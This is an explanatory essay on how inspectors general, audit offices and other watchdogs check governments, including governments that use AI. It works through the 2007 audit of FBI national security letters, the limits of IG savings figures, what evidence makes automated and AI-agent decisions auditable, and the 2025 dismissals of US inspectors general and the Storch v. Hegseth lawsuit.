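# Inspectors General, Auditors and Independent Agencies as Checks on Governments That Use AI

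## What watchdog offices are and what their independence rests on

Watchdog offices are public bodies that check other parts of government. They audit spending, investigate misconduct, take up citizens' complaints and publish what they find. Courts and parliaments check governments too, but a court waits until somebody sues, and members of parliament have little time and few specialists. Auditors and investigators therefore do most of the routine work of finding out what a ministry did. A weakness of this arrangement is that the government being checked often appoints and pays the people checking it, and holds the files they need.

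Many of these offices now also oversee AI administration, meaning government in which software makes or prepares a large share of official decisions, such as who receives a benefit, whose tax return an inspector opens and which traveller a border officer stops. An auditor used to read the file and question the official who signed it. Now the auditor may instead find a risk score and a supplier's contract, but no official who remembers making the decision. Oversight can therefore fail because the watchdog is not free to investigate or because no evidence is left for it to examine.

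### Five types of office

An inspector general (IG) works inside a US government agency, audits and investigates it, and reports both to the agency's head and to Congress. The Justice Department's IG, for instance, covers the FBI. IGs can subpoena documents from contractors and other outsiders, and some of their investigators carry guns and make arrests. They cannot order the agency to change anything. Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026), in *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General*, describe a job that has hardly changed in fifty years: IGs investigate and audit, refer cases for prosecution, and recommend. (Lang is herself New York State's IG, so this is partly a view from inside.)

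A supreme audit institution is a country's national audit office, separate from the bodies it audits. In the United States, this is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and is led by the Comptroller General. GAO issues reports and recommendations. Some audit offices have stronger powers. Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, for example, can fine officials.

An ombudsman investigates complaints against public bodies. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman can demand documents and conclude that a department treated someone unlawfully or unreasonably, but cannot overturn the department's decision. If the department does not act on that finding, the ombudsman can take the matter to the prime minister and then to Parliament.

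Ethics offices deal with officials' private interests. The US Office of Government Ethics oversees conflict-of-interest rules and financial disclosure across the executive branch. It has no investigators or prosecutors, so it depends on inspectors general and the Justice Department to pursue breaches.

An independent commission is an agency led by several members who serve fixed terms. By statute, they could be removed only for stated causes, and the Supreme Court ruled on that protection in June 2026. Some commissions can give other agencies binding orders. For example, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, can order an agency to reinstate someone it wrongly dismissed. Many others, such as the Federal Trade Commission, mostly regulate private firms, and check the government only in the limited sense that they hold powers a president was not supposed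 to exercise directly.

Few watchdog offices can give orders, partly because that would make it unclear who is responsible for a decision. If an auditor could direct a ministry, the minister could blame the auditor for the result, and the auditor would later have to audit her own decision. But because most watchdogs lack this power, a government that does not mind embarrassment can ignore them most of the time.

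### How the United States got inspectors general

American agencies had internal auditors before they had IGs, but those auditors usually worked for the managers whose programmes they audited. In the 1970s congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, and weak audit units that had failed to deal with it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a guide by Congress's research staff, a House committee responded by proposing to put every audit and investigation unit under one official who would answer directly to the Secretary and run no programmes. Congress enacted that model for the department in 1976 and for the new Department of Energy in 1977.

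A year later, the U.S. Congress passed the general version, the *Inspector General Act of 1978*, which placed IGs in 12 bodies: the departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Housing and Urban Development, the Interior, Labor and Transportation, and the Community Services Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency, the General Services Administration, NASA, the Small Business Administration and the Veterans' Administration. Mostly, the act brought existing auditors together. In Transportation, for example, it merged units from the department itself and from the aviation, highway and mass-transit administrations. President Jimmy Carter called the new officials "perhaps the most important new tools in the fight against fraud", a line still quoted by the IGs' coordinating body, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE).

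In 1978 Defense got only a study and a temporary duty to report, and it did not get an IG until 1982. Justice and Treasury got theirs in 1988, and the National Security Agency's IG came under the act only in 2010. The agencies with soldiers, police, tax collectors and spies were among the last to accept a statutory watchdog, and secret or automated decisions in those agencies could do a great deal of harm.

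Congress has substantially amended the act four times:

- In 1988 it extended IGs to smaller agencies, gave each large agency's IG a separate appropriation, and made the offices review one another's work.
- In 2008 it created CIGIE, with a committee to handle allegations against IGs themselves, and required advance notice to Congress before a removal.
- In 2016 it strengthened access to agency records and freed IGs to match data across government databases.
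- In 2022 it demanded fuller reasons for removals and restricted who may serve as an acting IG.

As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service counts 70 statutory inspectors general (IGs). Thirty-three are "establishment" IGs, who serve in cabinet departments and large agencies; the president appoints them with the Senate's consent. Thirty serve in "designated federal entities", smaller bodies such as the Peace Corps and the Securities and Exchange Commission, where the agency's head or board appoints them. The other seven have separate statutes. Five cover legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress, one covers the CIA, and one covers the intelligence community as a whole.

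Unlike an ordinary internal auditor, an IG reports to Congress as well as to the agency head. Twice a year the IG gives the agency head a report on the office's work and on recommendations that have not been carried out, and the head must send it to Congress within 30 days. For "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, the IG uses a seven-day letter, which goes to the agency head at once and which the head must send to Congress within seven calendar days. In both cases the head may attach comments but may not alter the text. Sending reports through the person they may embarrass is slightly odd, but it gives the head a chance to fix the problem first, and IGs can also go to Congress directly.

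### The standard for national audit offices

Audit offices have an international standard, though nobody can enforce it. Their world body, the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), adopted the Lima Declaration in 1977 and the Mexico Declaration in 2007. Both appear in INTOSAI's *Declarations of Lima and Mexico* (2013).

The Lima Declaration states that auditors can do their job only if they are independent of the bodies they audit and protected against outside influence. It recognizes that this independence can never be absolute, because an audit office is part of the state. It calls for the constitution to set out the office's existence, its basic powers and the procedure for removing its members, and for a supreme court to protect the office. It also distinguishes external audit from internal audit, whose staff necessarily answer to the head of the department.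 An American inspector general is somewhere between the two, because she works inside the department but has a legal right to continue her work when its head wants her to stop.

The Mexico Declaration has eight principles: a legal framework that works in practice, secure tenure for the head, a broad mandate, unrestricted access to information, a right and duty to report, freedom over the content and timing of reports, follow-up on recommendations, and adequate resources under the office's own management. INTOSAI conceded in the same document that no audit office met all of its detailed provisions. In 2011 the UN General Assembly encouraged, but did not require, member states to apply the principles of both declarations, and it did the same in resolution 79/231.

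### Six parts of independence

GAO once wrote that independence is, to a large extent, "a state of mind of the auditor". That may be true, but nobody can inspect a state of mind, so it is more practical to look at the statutes. Together, the American law and the two declarations suggest that independence has six parts, and an office can fail on any one of them even if it is strong on the other five. The parts are appointment, removal, budget and staff, access to records, freedom to choose and publish work, and follow-up by someone with power.

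Under American law, the president and Senate choose 35 of the 70 IGs, and the heads of the audited bodies choose the other 35. All must be chosen for their integrity and ability, without regard to party. A former GAO general counsel argued that independence grows with the distance between the appointer and the audited body. By that argument, IGs chosen by agency heads are less independent. Critics reply that presidential appointment can politicise the post and that slow confirmations leave it vacant for long periods. During a vacancy, an acting IG who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to avoid offending anyone.

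The rules on removal are the weakest part of the American design on paper. A president may dismiss an establishment IG for any reason, but must explain the decision to Congress 30 days ahead. By contrast, the Postal Service's IG can be removed only for cause, and only if seven of the nine postal governors and three members of a separate commission agree. INTOSAI's standard is a fixed term long enough for the auditor to work without fear of retaliation, but only two American IGs have a fixed term. The usual objection to for-cause protection, that it shelters poor performers, seems weak because poor performance can itself be a stated cause.

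A government can also weaken IGs less visibly, by restricting their money and staff. IGs hire their own people, and establishment IGs have their own line in the budget. The president's budget must show what each IG originally asked for, so Congress can at least see a cut. IGs at smaller agencies draw on their agency's account. Even money that Congress has appropriated may not be released. In September 2025 the White House budget office declined to release money appropriated for CIGIE, and for over a month the shared website for IG reports was offline, along with several IGs' own sites and their portals for reporting fraud.

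An inspector general's right to agency records is broad but limited. The U.S. Code's *Authority of Inspector General* entitles an IG to "timely access to all records" of the agency, but an IG cannot subpoena federal agencies. Under the 1978 act, an IG who met an unreasonable refusal was to report it to the agency's head, which helps when a subordinate is hiding something but not when the head is. Another section of the U.S. Code gives the Attorney General authority over the Justice Department's IG in audits that need sensitive information about, for example, open investigations or intelligence. The Lima Declaration gives auditors access to records "relating to financial management", and it is far from clear that a model's training data is such a record. The Mexico Declaration covers all the documents and information necessary for the auditor's duties, which suits software much better.

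Independence also rests on the freedom to choose what to audit and to publish the results. Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment and purpose of Offices of Inspector General*, neither an agency's head nor the deputy may stop an IG from starting or finishing an audit. Most IGs must post audit reports online within three days of submitting the final version, though the CIA's IG has no explicit duty to do so. INTOSAI says auditors should stay out of the management of the bodies they audit, which is awkward for American IGs because recent administrations have drawn them into designing anti-fraud programmes. It also says auditors should normally examine how officials carry out a policy, not the policy itself. That distinction is harder to draw with software. If a system flags families for a fraud inquiry above a certain score, the cut-off could count as policy or as execution, and whoever decides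 which it is also decides whether an auditor may criticise it.

Watchdogs do not control whether anyone acts on their findings. At Lima, the auditors asked that audited bodies be required to reply within a set time and state what they had done. Any further action depends on legislatures, prosecutors, ministers or voters. Eichenthal and colleagues argue that American IGs have long relied on support from both parties in Congress, and that this bipartisanship has collapsed. If they are right, a better-drafted statute will repair only part of the damage.

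### What an audit is, and what software changes

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards set beforehand. In practice, an audit has a criterion, evidence, a finding and a recommendation. For example, the criterion might be a law that requires a benefits office to hear a claimant before it stops a payment. The auditor draws 200 files of stopped payments as evidence and finds that 30 contain no trace of a hearing. The auditor then recommends that the office reopen those cases and block any stop order that lacks a hearing date. An investigation, by contrast, concerns what particular people did. The Department of Veterans Affairs' IG has done both on waiting times, auditing the data across a regional network of hospitals and investigating employees at one medical centre for allegedly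 manipulating the figures.

Auditors usually work from samples, which can miss rare but systematic software faults. If a fault affects one decision in a thousand, an auditor who draws 200 files at random has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of seeing even one bad case, and would need roughly 3,000 files for a 95% chance. When human clerks make errors at that rate, the errors are often unrelated, but a system that decides two million cases would wrong 2,000 people, possibly all in the same way and for the same reason.

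Auditing computers is an old practice. In 1977 INTOSAI already wanted audits of electronic data processing to cover planning, economical use, staff expertise, misuse and the usefulness of the information produced. It did not list whether a computer had treated a particular citizen lawfully. How hard that is to determine depends on the kind of software that made the decision.

Systems that follow fixed rules are the easiest to audit, arguably easier than a human official. The same input gives the same output, so an auditor can compare the code with the statute line by line and test it on invented cases. A mistake repeats in every matching case, which is terrible for the people affected but makes it easier to prove once someone has found it.

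A statistical model calculates a score from patterns in past cases. No law sets the weight it gives to a postcode, and it is hard to show that a single score is wrong. The auditor therefore has to measure error rates over many cases, compare them between groups, and examine the training data and the cut-off score. The audit also needs a criterion, so someone must decide beforehand what error rate is acceptable.

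With a language model, even repeating the decision is difficult. The answer depends on the exact instructions, any documents supplied with them and often chance, and the supplier may change the model without renaming it. Any reasons the model writes out are also generated text, so although they may be accurate, an auditor cannot assume that they describe what produced the answer.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it search databases, send letters or change records over many steps. Because there may be no single decision to audit, the auditor has to reconstruct the sequence of actions and check, at each step, what the agent had permission to do and who had granted that permission.

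None of this makes audit impossible. Auditors could never see inside an official's head either; they relied on the paper the official left behind. The property that matters is auditability, meaning that an outsider can establish from evidence what a system did, why, and under whose authority. Verma and colleagues separate it from transparency (information about the system is available) and from explainability (people can understand how it reaches a result). A system can be opaque and still auditable if its operators keep the right evidence. Developers often regard such documentation as optional and a waste of time, which is a reason to demand it before deployment. For each decision, an auditor needs at least:

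- the version of the model or rules that ran that day, with its instructions and settings, since otherwise the audit may test a different system from the one that decided;
- the inputs as they stood at the time, including errors that someone has since corrected;
- the output, recorded separately from what the official then did with it;
- the reasons, which for fixed rules means the rule that applied, for a statistical model the score, cut-off and main factors, and for a language model or an agent the source material and actions together with the legal ground on which the agency relied;
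- the responsible person, by name or post, who had authority over the decision and could have stopped it.

The last item is more a legal matter than an engineering one. Under the Lima Declaration, a government stays "fully and solely responsible for its acts and omissions", and buying the software from a supplier does not change that.

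## The 2007 audit of the FBI's national security letters

A national security letter is a written demand from the FBI to a telephone company, bank, internet provider or credit agency for a customer's records. No judge reviews it first. The records can show whom someone called, where she banks and how much she owes, but the FBI cannot legally use the letters to get the content of calls or emails. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* compares them to administrative subpoenas, which agencies also issue on their own authority.

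Before 2001, the records had to concern a foreign power or its agent, and only senior officials at headquarters could sign the letters. The Patriot Act, passed weeks after the September 11 attacks, required only that the records be relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. It also let the heads of all 56 field offices sign the letters. Requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to about 39,000 in 2003 and 56,000 in 2004.

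At that volume, the letters are a good stand-in for the decisions governments now hand to software. The test was easy to meet, the wording was standard, and officials applied the test thousands of times a year. The companies usually had to keep the demand secret, so the people whose records the FBI took did not know they had anything to complain about. If the FBI kept making the same mistake, an auditor with access to the files was the person most likely to notice.

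### What the auditors did and found

In March 2006 Congress renewed the FBI's powers and, in the same law, ordered the Justice Department's IG to examine the use of the letters, including any "improper or illegal use". The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007) covers 2003 and 2004, as the law required, and 2005, which the IG, Glenn Fine, chose to add.

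His staff interviewed more than 100 FBI employees and examined over 31,000 documents. In May and June 2006 they visited the field offices in Chicago, New York, Philadelphia and San Francisco, where they reviewed 293 letters from 77 counterterrorism and counterintelligence files, reading up to five per file. For each letter they compared the agent's memo justifying the demand, the initials of those who approved it, the letter itself and the records received in response. They checked all of this against the statutes, the Attorney General's guidelines and the FBI's own policy.

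The auditors found 22 possible violations of the sort that FBI staff must report to the bureau's lawyers, who decide whether to tell the president's Intelligence Oversight Board. The violations came from 17 of the 77 files reviewed (22%), and nobody had reported any of them. Ten were mistakes by the companies that received the letters, such as sending telephone records for longer periods than the FBI had requested. The other 12 were the FBI's, including two in a counterintelligence case where agents demanded full credit reports, which the law allows only in terrorism cases. Other FBI errors were closer to bad paperwork, and in seven of them the FBI could lawfully have obtained the records anyway.

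The 77 files were not a random sample, so a standard margin of error around the 22% figure does not apply to the FBI as a whole. The IG called the sample "judgmental", meaning that the auditors used their own judgement to choose it, and he had picked the four offices from the eight that made the most requests. Heavy users might have been more practised than other offices, or more rushed. Fine wrote that he had no reason to think the four offices were unusual, which is weaker than having evidence that they were typical. If the sample had been random, the usual margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 77), or about 9 percentage points either way, and the Wilson method, which copes better with small samples, would give a 95% range of about 14% to 33%. Even within the 77 files, 22% may well be too low, because the auditors stopped at five letters and some files held more.

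This hardly affects the main conclusion. The auditors found a possible violation in 22 of 293 letters, or 7.5%. The FBI counted about 44,000 letters issued in such cases over the three years, so the same rate would mean some 3,300 possible violations. Even a rate a tenth as high would mean 330, compared with the 26 that FBI staff had reported.

The agent's supervisor, the field office's chief lawyer, an assistant head of the office and the head were all supposed to check each letter before it went out. In the seven paperwork cases, reviewers at three levels missed letters that carried the wrong certification or asked for records nobody had approved. The auditors could not always tell who had signed a letter, because three of the four offices kept no signed copies. The lawyers worked for the head of the office, whose supervisors had already approved the investigation. When one chief lawyer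 informally asked 22 of his colleagues whether they would approve a particular request, some would have done so for reasons other than its merits. A government that relies on officials to approve a computer's decisions should probably expect similar problems.

### The database and the emergency letters

Congress knew how many letters the FBI sent only from reports based on a database in the FBI's legal office. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General compared the database with the 77 files and found 17% more letters in the files, and 22% more requests (one letter can contain many requests). The office estimated that about 8,850 requests, or 6%, were missing from the database as a whole, but it could not give an exact figure because a malfunction had destroyed an unknown amount of data.

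Some of these errors came from the design of the software. When nobody filled in the number of requests, the database entered zero. For bank and telephone records, it listed the subject of the investigation as a foreigner by default. The auditors found the wrong status in the database for 12% of the files. Every one of these errors listed an American, or a presumed American, as a foreigner, whereas random typing mistakes would have gone in both directions. Because of these errors, Congress received too low a count of investigations into Americans.

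The most serious finding concerned "exigent letters", emergency requests with no basis in the statute. Between March 2003 and December 2005, a headquarters unit sent at least 739 of them to three telephone companies, asking about roughly 3,000 phone numbers. The unit had copied the form from one the New York office used to investigate the September 11 hijackers. None of the signers had authority to sign a national security letter. The signers claimed that there was an emergency and that prosecutors already had a request for a subpoena. Often there was no emergency, and officials in the unit admitted to the IG that they had not sent prosecutors any request beforehand.

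The IG's staff drew a random sample of 88 exigent letters. They checked the papers for the first 25 and could not confirm the claim about a subpoena in any of them. If the claim had been true of 11% of the letters, the chance of finding no true case in 25 would have been about 5%. This calculation assumes that the FBI kept the relevant papers, but its record-keeping was poor. The unit did not log whether a proper demand had followed each letter, and left the telephone companies to keep track.

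FBI lawyers learned of the practice in late 2004, and one of them concluded that it did not comply with the statute. For nearly two years they advised the unit to use exigent letters only in true emergencies. They also offered staff to help issue lawful letters faster, but the unit never accepted. The lawyers had the facts more than two years before the public did, but the matter became a scandal only after an outside audit.

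### What changed afterwards

On the day the audit was published, the FBI (2007) called the letters "indispensable" and welcomed the IG's agreement that they were valuable. According to a statement in beSpacific's *DOJ OIG Report Documents FBI Underreporting Use of National Security Letter*, the Attorney General commended the IG and said that such mistakes would not be tolerated. Eleven days later, Fine presented his findings to the House Judiciary Committee in *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Requests* (2007).

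Critics thought Fine had been too gentle in finding no intentional violations in the field offices' files and no sign of criminal misconduct. The American Civil Liberties Union's *5 Myths About the Bush Administration's Use of National Security Letters* (2007) objected that agents had knowingly gone around the law by making false statements to telephone companies. The ACLU seems right about the exigent letters, at least after the lawyers' warnings in 2004. Fine's reading fits the field files better, because most of the FBI's errors there came from confusion between two similar statutes or from careless checking.

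The IG made ten recommendations, including that the FBI keep signed copies, repair the database, record when a letter concerned someone who was not a suspect, stop the improper use of exigent letters and make sure its lawyers reviewed requests independently. The FBI set up an Office of Integrity and Compliance and sent its own inspectors to re-examine letters in the field. Fine then audited the inspectors' work, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2008) lists possible violations they had missed at three field offices. It also shows that FBI staff reported 84 possible violations in 2006, nearly ten times the yearly rate for 2003 to 2005. Better reporting probably explains most of the jump, since the IG's staff were visiting field offices that summer and the FBI issued its first full guidance on what to report that November.

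*National Security Letters* (Grossman and Stimson 2008), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, stressed that the same follow-up credited the FBI with "significant progress". The IG investigated the exigent letters separately and published a report on them in 2010.

Seven years after the first audit, the IG was still following up on its recommendations in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2014). Agents still mistyped telephone numbers and email addresses, and sometimes received the wrong person's records as a result, according to Security Magazine's *Audit Finds FBI Progress in Handling National Security Letters*. The auditors also complained that the FBI had insisted on redacting details the auditors wanted to publish. Officials did not lift the redactions on two pages of the 2007 report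 until 2016, after the New York Times had sued. The FBI still does not need a judge's approval to send a letter, and whether it should is for Congress to decide, not an auditor.

### What the savings figures measure

One good audit does not prove that IGs are worth what they cost. The usual evidence is a ratio. CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* for fiscal 2025 credits the IGs with $65.6 billion in potential savings on a combined budget of about $3.9 billion, or roughly $17 for every dollar. For fiscal 2024, the last full year before the president dismissed many of the IGs, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee gives over $71 billion, or $18 per dollar. The 2025 total has three parts:

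| Part | Amount | Per dollar of budget | What the IGs count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds to be put to better use | $22.9 billion | $5.9 | Money an agency could save or use better if it followed the advice |
| Questioned costs | $22.1 billion | $5.7 | Past spending that auditors challenged |
| Investigative receivables and recoveries | $20.6 billion | $5.3 | Fines, restitution and settlements, plus voluntary repayments |

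The first two parts, which make up more than two-thirds of the total, are amounts that IGs put in their recommendations, and CIGIE notes that managers may disagree with them. A questioned cost is also not necessarily a loss. The Agriculture Department's IG questioned $548 million in grants because the department could not show how it had ensured that the money went to authorised purposes, but some of it may have been spent properly. The IG made four recommendations, and the department had settled its response to only two by the time of CIGIE's report. A recommendation still counts in the savings for the year the IG made it, even if the agency never carries it out.

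Even the third part includes money that courts have ordered people to pay, whether or not they ever pay it, and IGs often share the credit with the FBI or state police. More than one IG may report the same contract audit. The budget figure leaves out the intelligence agencies' IGs, whose budgets are secret. The total also varies widely, from about $41 billion in fiscal 2019 to $93 billion in fiscal 2023, and IGs probably did not become more than twice as effective in those four years. The figure still has some value, but "$17 back for every dollar" counts advice and court orders, and the cash that reaches the Treasury must be much less.

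The report's ten-year table of funds to be put to better use also contains a typo. The 2018 entry has a full stop in place of a comma, so the sum counts $21.1 billion as $21.1 million and the printed total is about $21 billion too low. Anyone can find the error because the council of auditors printed the yearly figures beside the total.

The savings figures also don't capture the value of work like the audit of the letters. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's web page for the 2014 review lists $0 in questioned costs and $0 in funds for better use, so an IG trying to improve the ratio would have had little reason to open those 77 files.

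### Do IGs count the wrong things?

Paul Light, a scholar of public administration, is the best-known critic of what IGs choose to count. The Congressional Research Service still cites his *Monitoring Government* (1993) for the history of the office. Light argued that IGs had settled into checking whether officials had followed the rules, because this produces quick, countable results that members of Congress can take credit for. They gave much less attention to whether programmes worked or whether agencies had the staff and systems to do the job, so a department could pass its audits and still fail the people it served. More than thirty years later, Eichenthal and colleagues argue, much as Light did, that IGs are still judged mostly by arrests, indictments and money, and should be judged by whether government improves.

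The letters audit partly supports Light's view. The auditors could count violations because they could compare the files with the law. Congress had also asked whether the letters were effective, and the IG could report little on that beyond testimony. Agents called the letters "our bread and butter", but nobody could say how often they had helped in a criminal case, because the FBI did not label the information that came from them.

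On the other hand, the limits on the letters exist to protect people's privacy, so checking compliance with them also helps check whether the protection works. Fine's recommendations also addressed what Light called capacity, since they dealt with records, guidance and the independence of lawyers. IGs do more performance work than they once did, and the Congressional Research Service expects growing demand for reviews of whether programmes are effective. However, an IG who judges whether a policy succeeds is easier to accuse of taking sides.

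IGs have also misbehaved. In 2022 Charles Edwards, a former acting IG of the Department of Homeland Security, pleaded guilty to stealing software and databases from the office he had run. In fiscal 2025 CIGIE's committee for complaints against IGs received 4,178 communications, opened 119 cases and completed four investigations. Many of the communications were duplicates or outside the committee's authority, so the small number of investigations does not by itself show that IGs protect one another. IGs must also review one another's audits at least once every three years. These reviews test whether an office follows auditing standards, but an office can follow the standards while choosing safe subjects.

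## The removal of United States inspectors general in 2025

Inspector General Glenn Fine published an embarrassing audit of the FBI in 2007 and a follow-up in 2008, and kept his job both times, although President George W. Bush could legally have removed him for any reason. *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, a 2026 essay in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, argues that inspectors general had more independence in practice than the law gave them, and that Congress usually defended it. President Donald Trump broke with that custom by removing inspectors general on the fifth day of his second term.

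### The dismissals and how to count them

Late on Friday 24 January 2025, Sergio Gor, who ran the White House personnel office, sent 17 inspectors general (IGs) the same two-sentence email. He wrote that their positions were terminated immediately "due to changing priorities" and thanked them for their service. *Undoing Accountability*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reproduces the text (Pasternak, 2026). The agencies then cut off the IGs' access to devices, networks and buildings. The Washington Times (2025) lists Defense, State, Energy, Commerce and Transportation among the departments that lost their IGs. Presidents fill 35 IG posts, so Trump had emptied about half of them.

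Pasternak describes four more removals that year:

| Date (2025) | Official | Post | What had happened just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Paul Martin | IG, US Agency for International Development (USAID) | The day before, his office warned that staff cuts and the freeze on foreign aid had weakened checks on humanitarian spending |
| 4 June | René Rocque | Acting IG, Department of Education | Twelve days earlier, she told Congress that the department was denying her office documents, staff and information |
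| October | Parisa Salehi | IG, Export-Import Bank | Pasternak mentions no dispute |
| Early November | Joe Allen | Acting IG, Federal Housing Finance Agency | He was preparing to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating |

Sources give different totals mainly because they stop counting at different dates and disagree about acting IGs. The total for 24 January is 17. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 removals "early" in the term, probably because it includes Martin. Adding Salehi makes 19, and adding the two acting IGs makes Pasternak's total of 21. Executive Functions gives "around 20". The total of 21 may be slightly low, because Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* had counted three replaced acting IGs by September 2025, before Allen lost his post.

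Martin's five-page warning concerned $8.2 billion in humanitarian aid that USAID had committed but not yet paid out. The administration's stated reason for dismantling USAID was poor monitoring of its funds, but it had by then sent home more than 90% of the staff in the bureau responsible for the aid. Martin's office said the agency could no longer properly vet the groups receiving the money or monitor what they did with it.

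The timing suggests retaliation in at least three of the four later cases, but doesn't prove it. Retaliation explains the January dismissals less well, since the 17 IGs had almost no time to investigate the new administration. Some may have angered Trump during his first term, but it seems more likely that he generally wanted his own people in these posts, as he said of the 17, "They're not my people."

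### The duty to give notice

Trump could dismiss IGs at will, but he had to notify both houses of Congress in writing 30 days ahead. Since 2022 the notice has had to contain a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". It must also disclose any open or completed inquiry into the IG. Joe Biden followed this procedure in 2024 when he removed the IG of the Railroad Retirement Board.

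Congress received no notice of the dismissals in January 2025, though the administration gave several explanations to others. Gor's emails cited changing priorities. Trump told reporters that he did not know the IGs, that "some people thought that some were unfair or some were not doing their job", and that dismissing them was standard. A White House statement called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". None of these explanations was specific to any individual IG. The dismissals were also not standard for recent presidents, since Barack Obama and Biden each removed only one IG, both for alleged cause.

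The government made two arguments in court. The narrower one, which Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al* summarises, was that the statute requires notice but does not make the president wait 30 days before acting. This is hard to reconcile with the text, which requires notice 30 days before the removal. The broader, constitutional argument was that Congress may not obstruct the president's decision to dismiss a subordinate, because Article II gives him the executive power and he needs subordinates he trusts to exercise it.

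Eric Soskin, the Transportation Department's former IG, supported the president in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025), apparently defending his own dismissal. He argued that removal at will is the "overwhelming default rule" and that the narrow exceptions do not cover IGs.

The constitutional argument seems stronger against a law that limits a president's reasons for removing an official than against one that requires him to explain the removal and wait a month. The notice rule still restrains the president somewhat, because an inspector general he no longer trusts keeps access to the agency's files and can issue subpoenas during that month. No court has yet decided whether that restraint is constitutional.

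### Storch v. Hegseth

On 12 February 2025 eight of the dismissed IGs sued. They had served at the departments of Defense, Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, State, Agriculture, Education and Labor, and at the Small Business Administration. According to *Storch v. Hegseth*, a case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they asked for a declaration that they were still the lawful IGs, an order to stop the agencies obstructing them, and back pay. Twenty-nine Senate Democrats filed a brief supporting them, and Florida filed one supporting the government.

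Judge Ana Reyes refused emergency relief two days later. At a hearing in March she worried that reinstatement would achieve little, because Trump could put the IGs on leave at once, notify Congress and remove them again a month later. She was also uncomfortable with letting him break the law without consequence.

In her ruling on 24 September 2025, the judge called it "obvious" that Trump had violated the statute, since he had given Congress neither notice nor reasons. But to get an injunction, the plaintiffs also had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award such as money could not make good. In her view, Trump had unlawfully deprived them of 30 days in office, because he could lawfully have removed them after that.

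Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that even if the notice rule is constitutional, being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm". She therefore did not need to decide whether it is constitutional.

This reasoning is sound for the eight plaintiffs, but it leaves the notice rule with very little force. Losing a month in office is always a temporary harm, so a dismissed IG can hardly ever get an injunction for it. The notice was also meant for Congress, which could have used the month to ask what each IG was investigating and to object. Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin wrote to Trump about the missing notice soon after the dismissals, but Congress was not a party to the case. Less than a month after the ruling, Trump dismissed Salehi, again without proper notice or reasons.

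Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to remove members of independent commissions. The court expanded that power in June 2026. On 13 July the two sides in the inspectors general case reported back to Reyes. A week later she told them to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and to schedule a conference for the week of 24 August. As of late July she had awarded the plaintiffs nothing.

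The amount at stake may be small. If Trump could have lawfully removed the IGs after 30 days, the obvious award is a month's salary each. The IGs could answer that the 30 days never began because he never gave notice, so he owes them more. Reinstatement is even less practical now than in 2025, since the Senate has confirmed new IGs for six of the eight posts.

### Who runs the offices now

After Trump dismissed several IGs in 2020, Congress tried to stop presidents from replacing them with allies. Under the 2022 rules, the IG's first assistant takes over automatically when an IG leaves. The president may choose someone else, but only another IG or a senior employee of an IG's office who worked there for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy. The president must also notify Congress 30 days ahead and explain the choice.

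These rules have largely held. Executive Functions reports that each time Trump passed over a first assistant, he appears to have chosen someone eligible and written to Congress about it, though in the letters he says he is not conceding any limit on his removal power. His compliance matters because more than three-quarters of the presidentially appointed posts were vacant as of October 2025. Career officials, not presidential allies, have run most offices.

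The rules have at least two gaps. First, they limit who can replace an acting IG but do not stop the president from removing one, as Rocque's case shows. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* quotes Trump's letter to Congress about her removal, in which he wrote that new leadership would better reflect his administration's "changed priorities", although an IG is not supposed to reflect any administration's priorities. Second, every newly confirmed IG becomes eligible to run another office as well, so the number of loyal candidates grows as the Senate confirms more of Trump's nominees.

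By spring 2026 the Senate had confirmed eight inspectors general (IGs). According to Pasternak, six of them had held political or policy jobs under Trump, and at least three had worked for the agency head they now oversee. Christopher Fox advised the Director of National Intelligence before he became IG for the intelligence community, and John Walk went straight from advising the Agriculture Secretary to serving as the department's IG. Cheryl Mason advised the Veterans Affairs Secretary for about six months before she became that department's IG. Mason also knew the department from chairing the Board of Veterans' Appeals, but that experience doesn't remove the conflict of interest when she must investigate her former boss.

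Some of the new IGs see the job differently. T. March Bell, the IG for Health and Human Services, described his role as investigating "to support the initiatives of President Trump". At Defense, Platte Moring froze his staff's proposal to review how the military chose targets in its strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. He wanted to consult the department's leaders first and worried that the review could become "highly political". He seems to have waited for the department's approval, which the law does not require outside certain national security cases, though an IG may have good reasons to talk to a department before starting a review.

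Career officials have also avoided difficult subjects. The Justice Department IG's office declined to investigate allegations that the FBI had fired employees for political reasons, partly because of "limited resources". A career deputy was running the office at the time, but Trump's nominee for the permanent post was already working there as a senior adviser. The Congressional Research Service has noted reports that political appointees now hold management jobs in some other IGs' offices that used to exclude them.

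### Fewer staff, fewer reports and lost access

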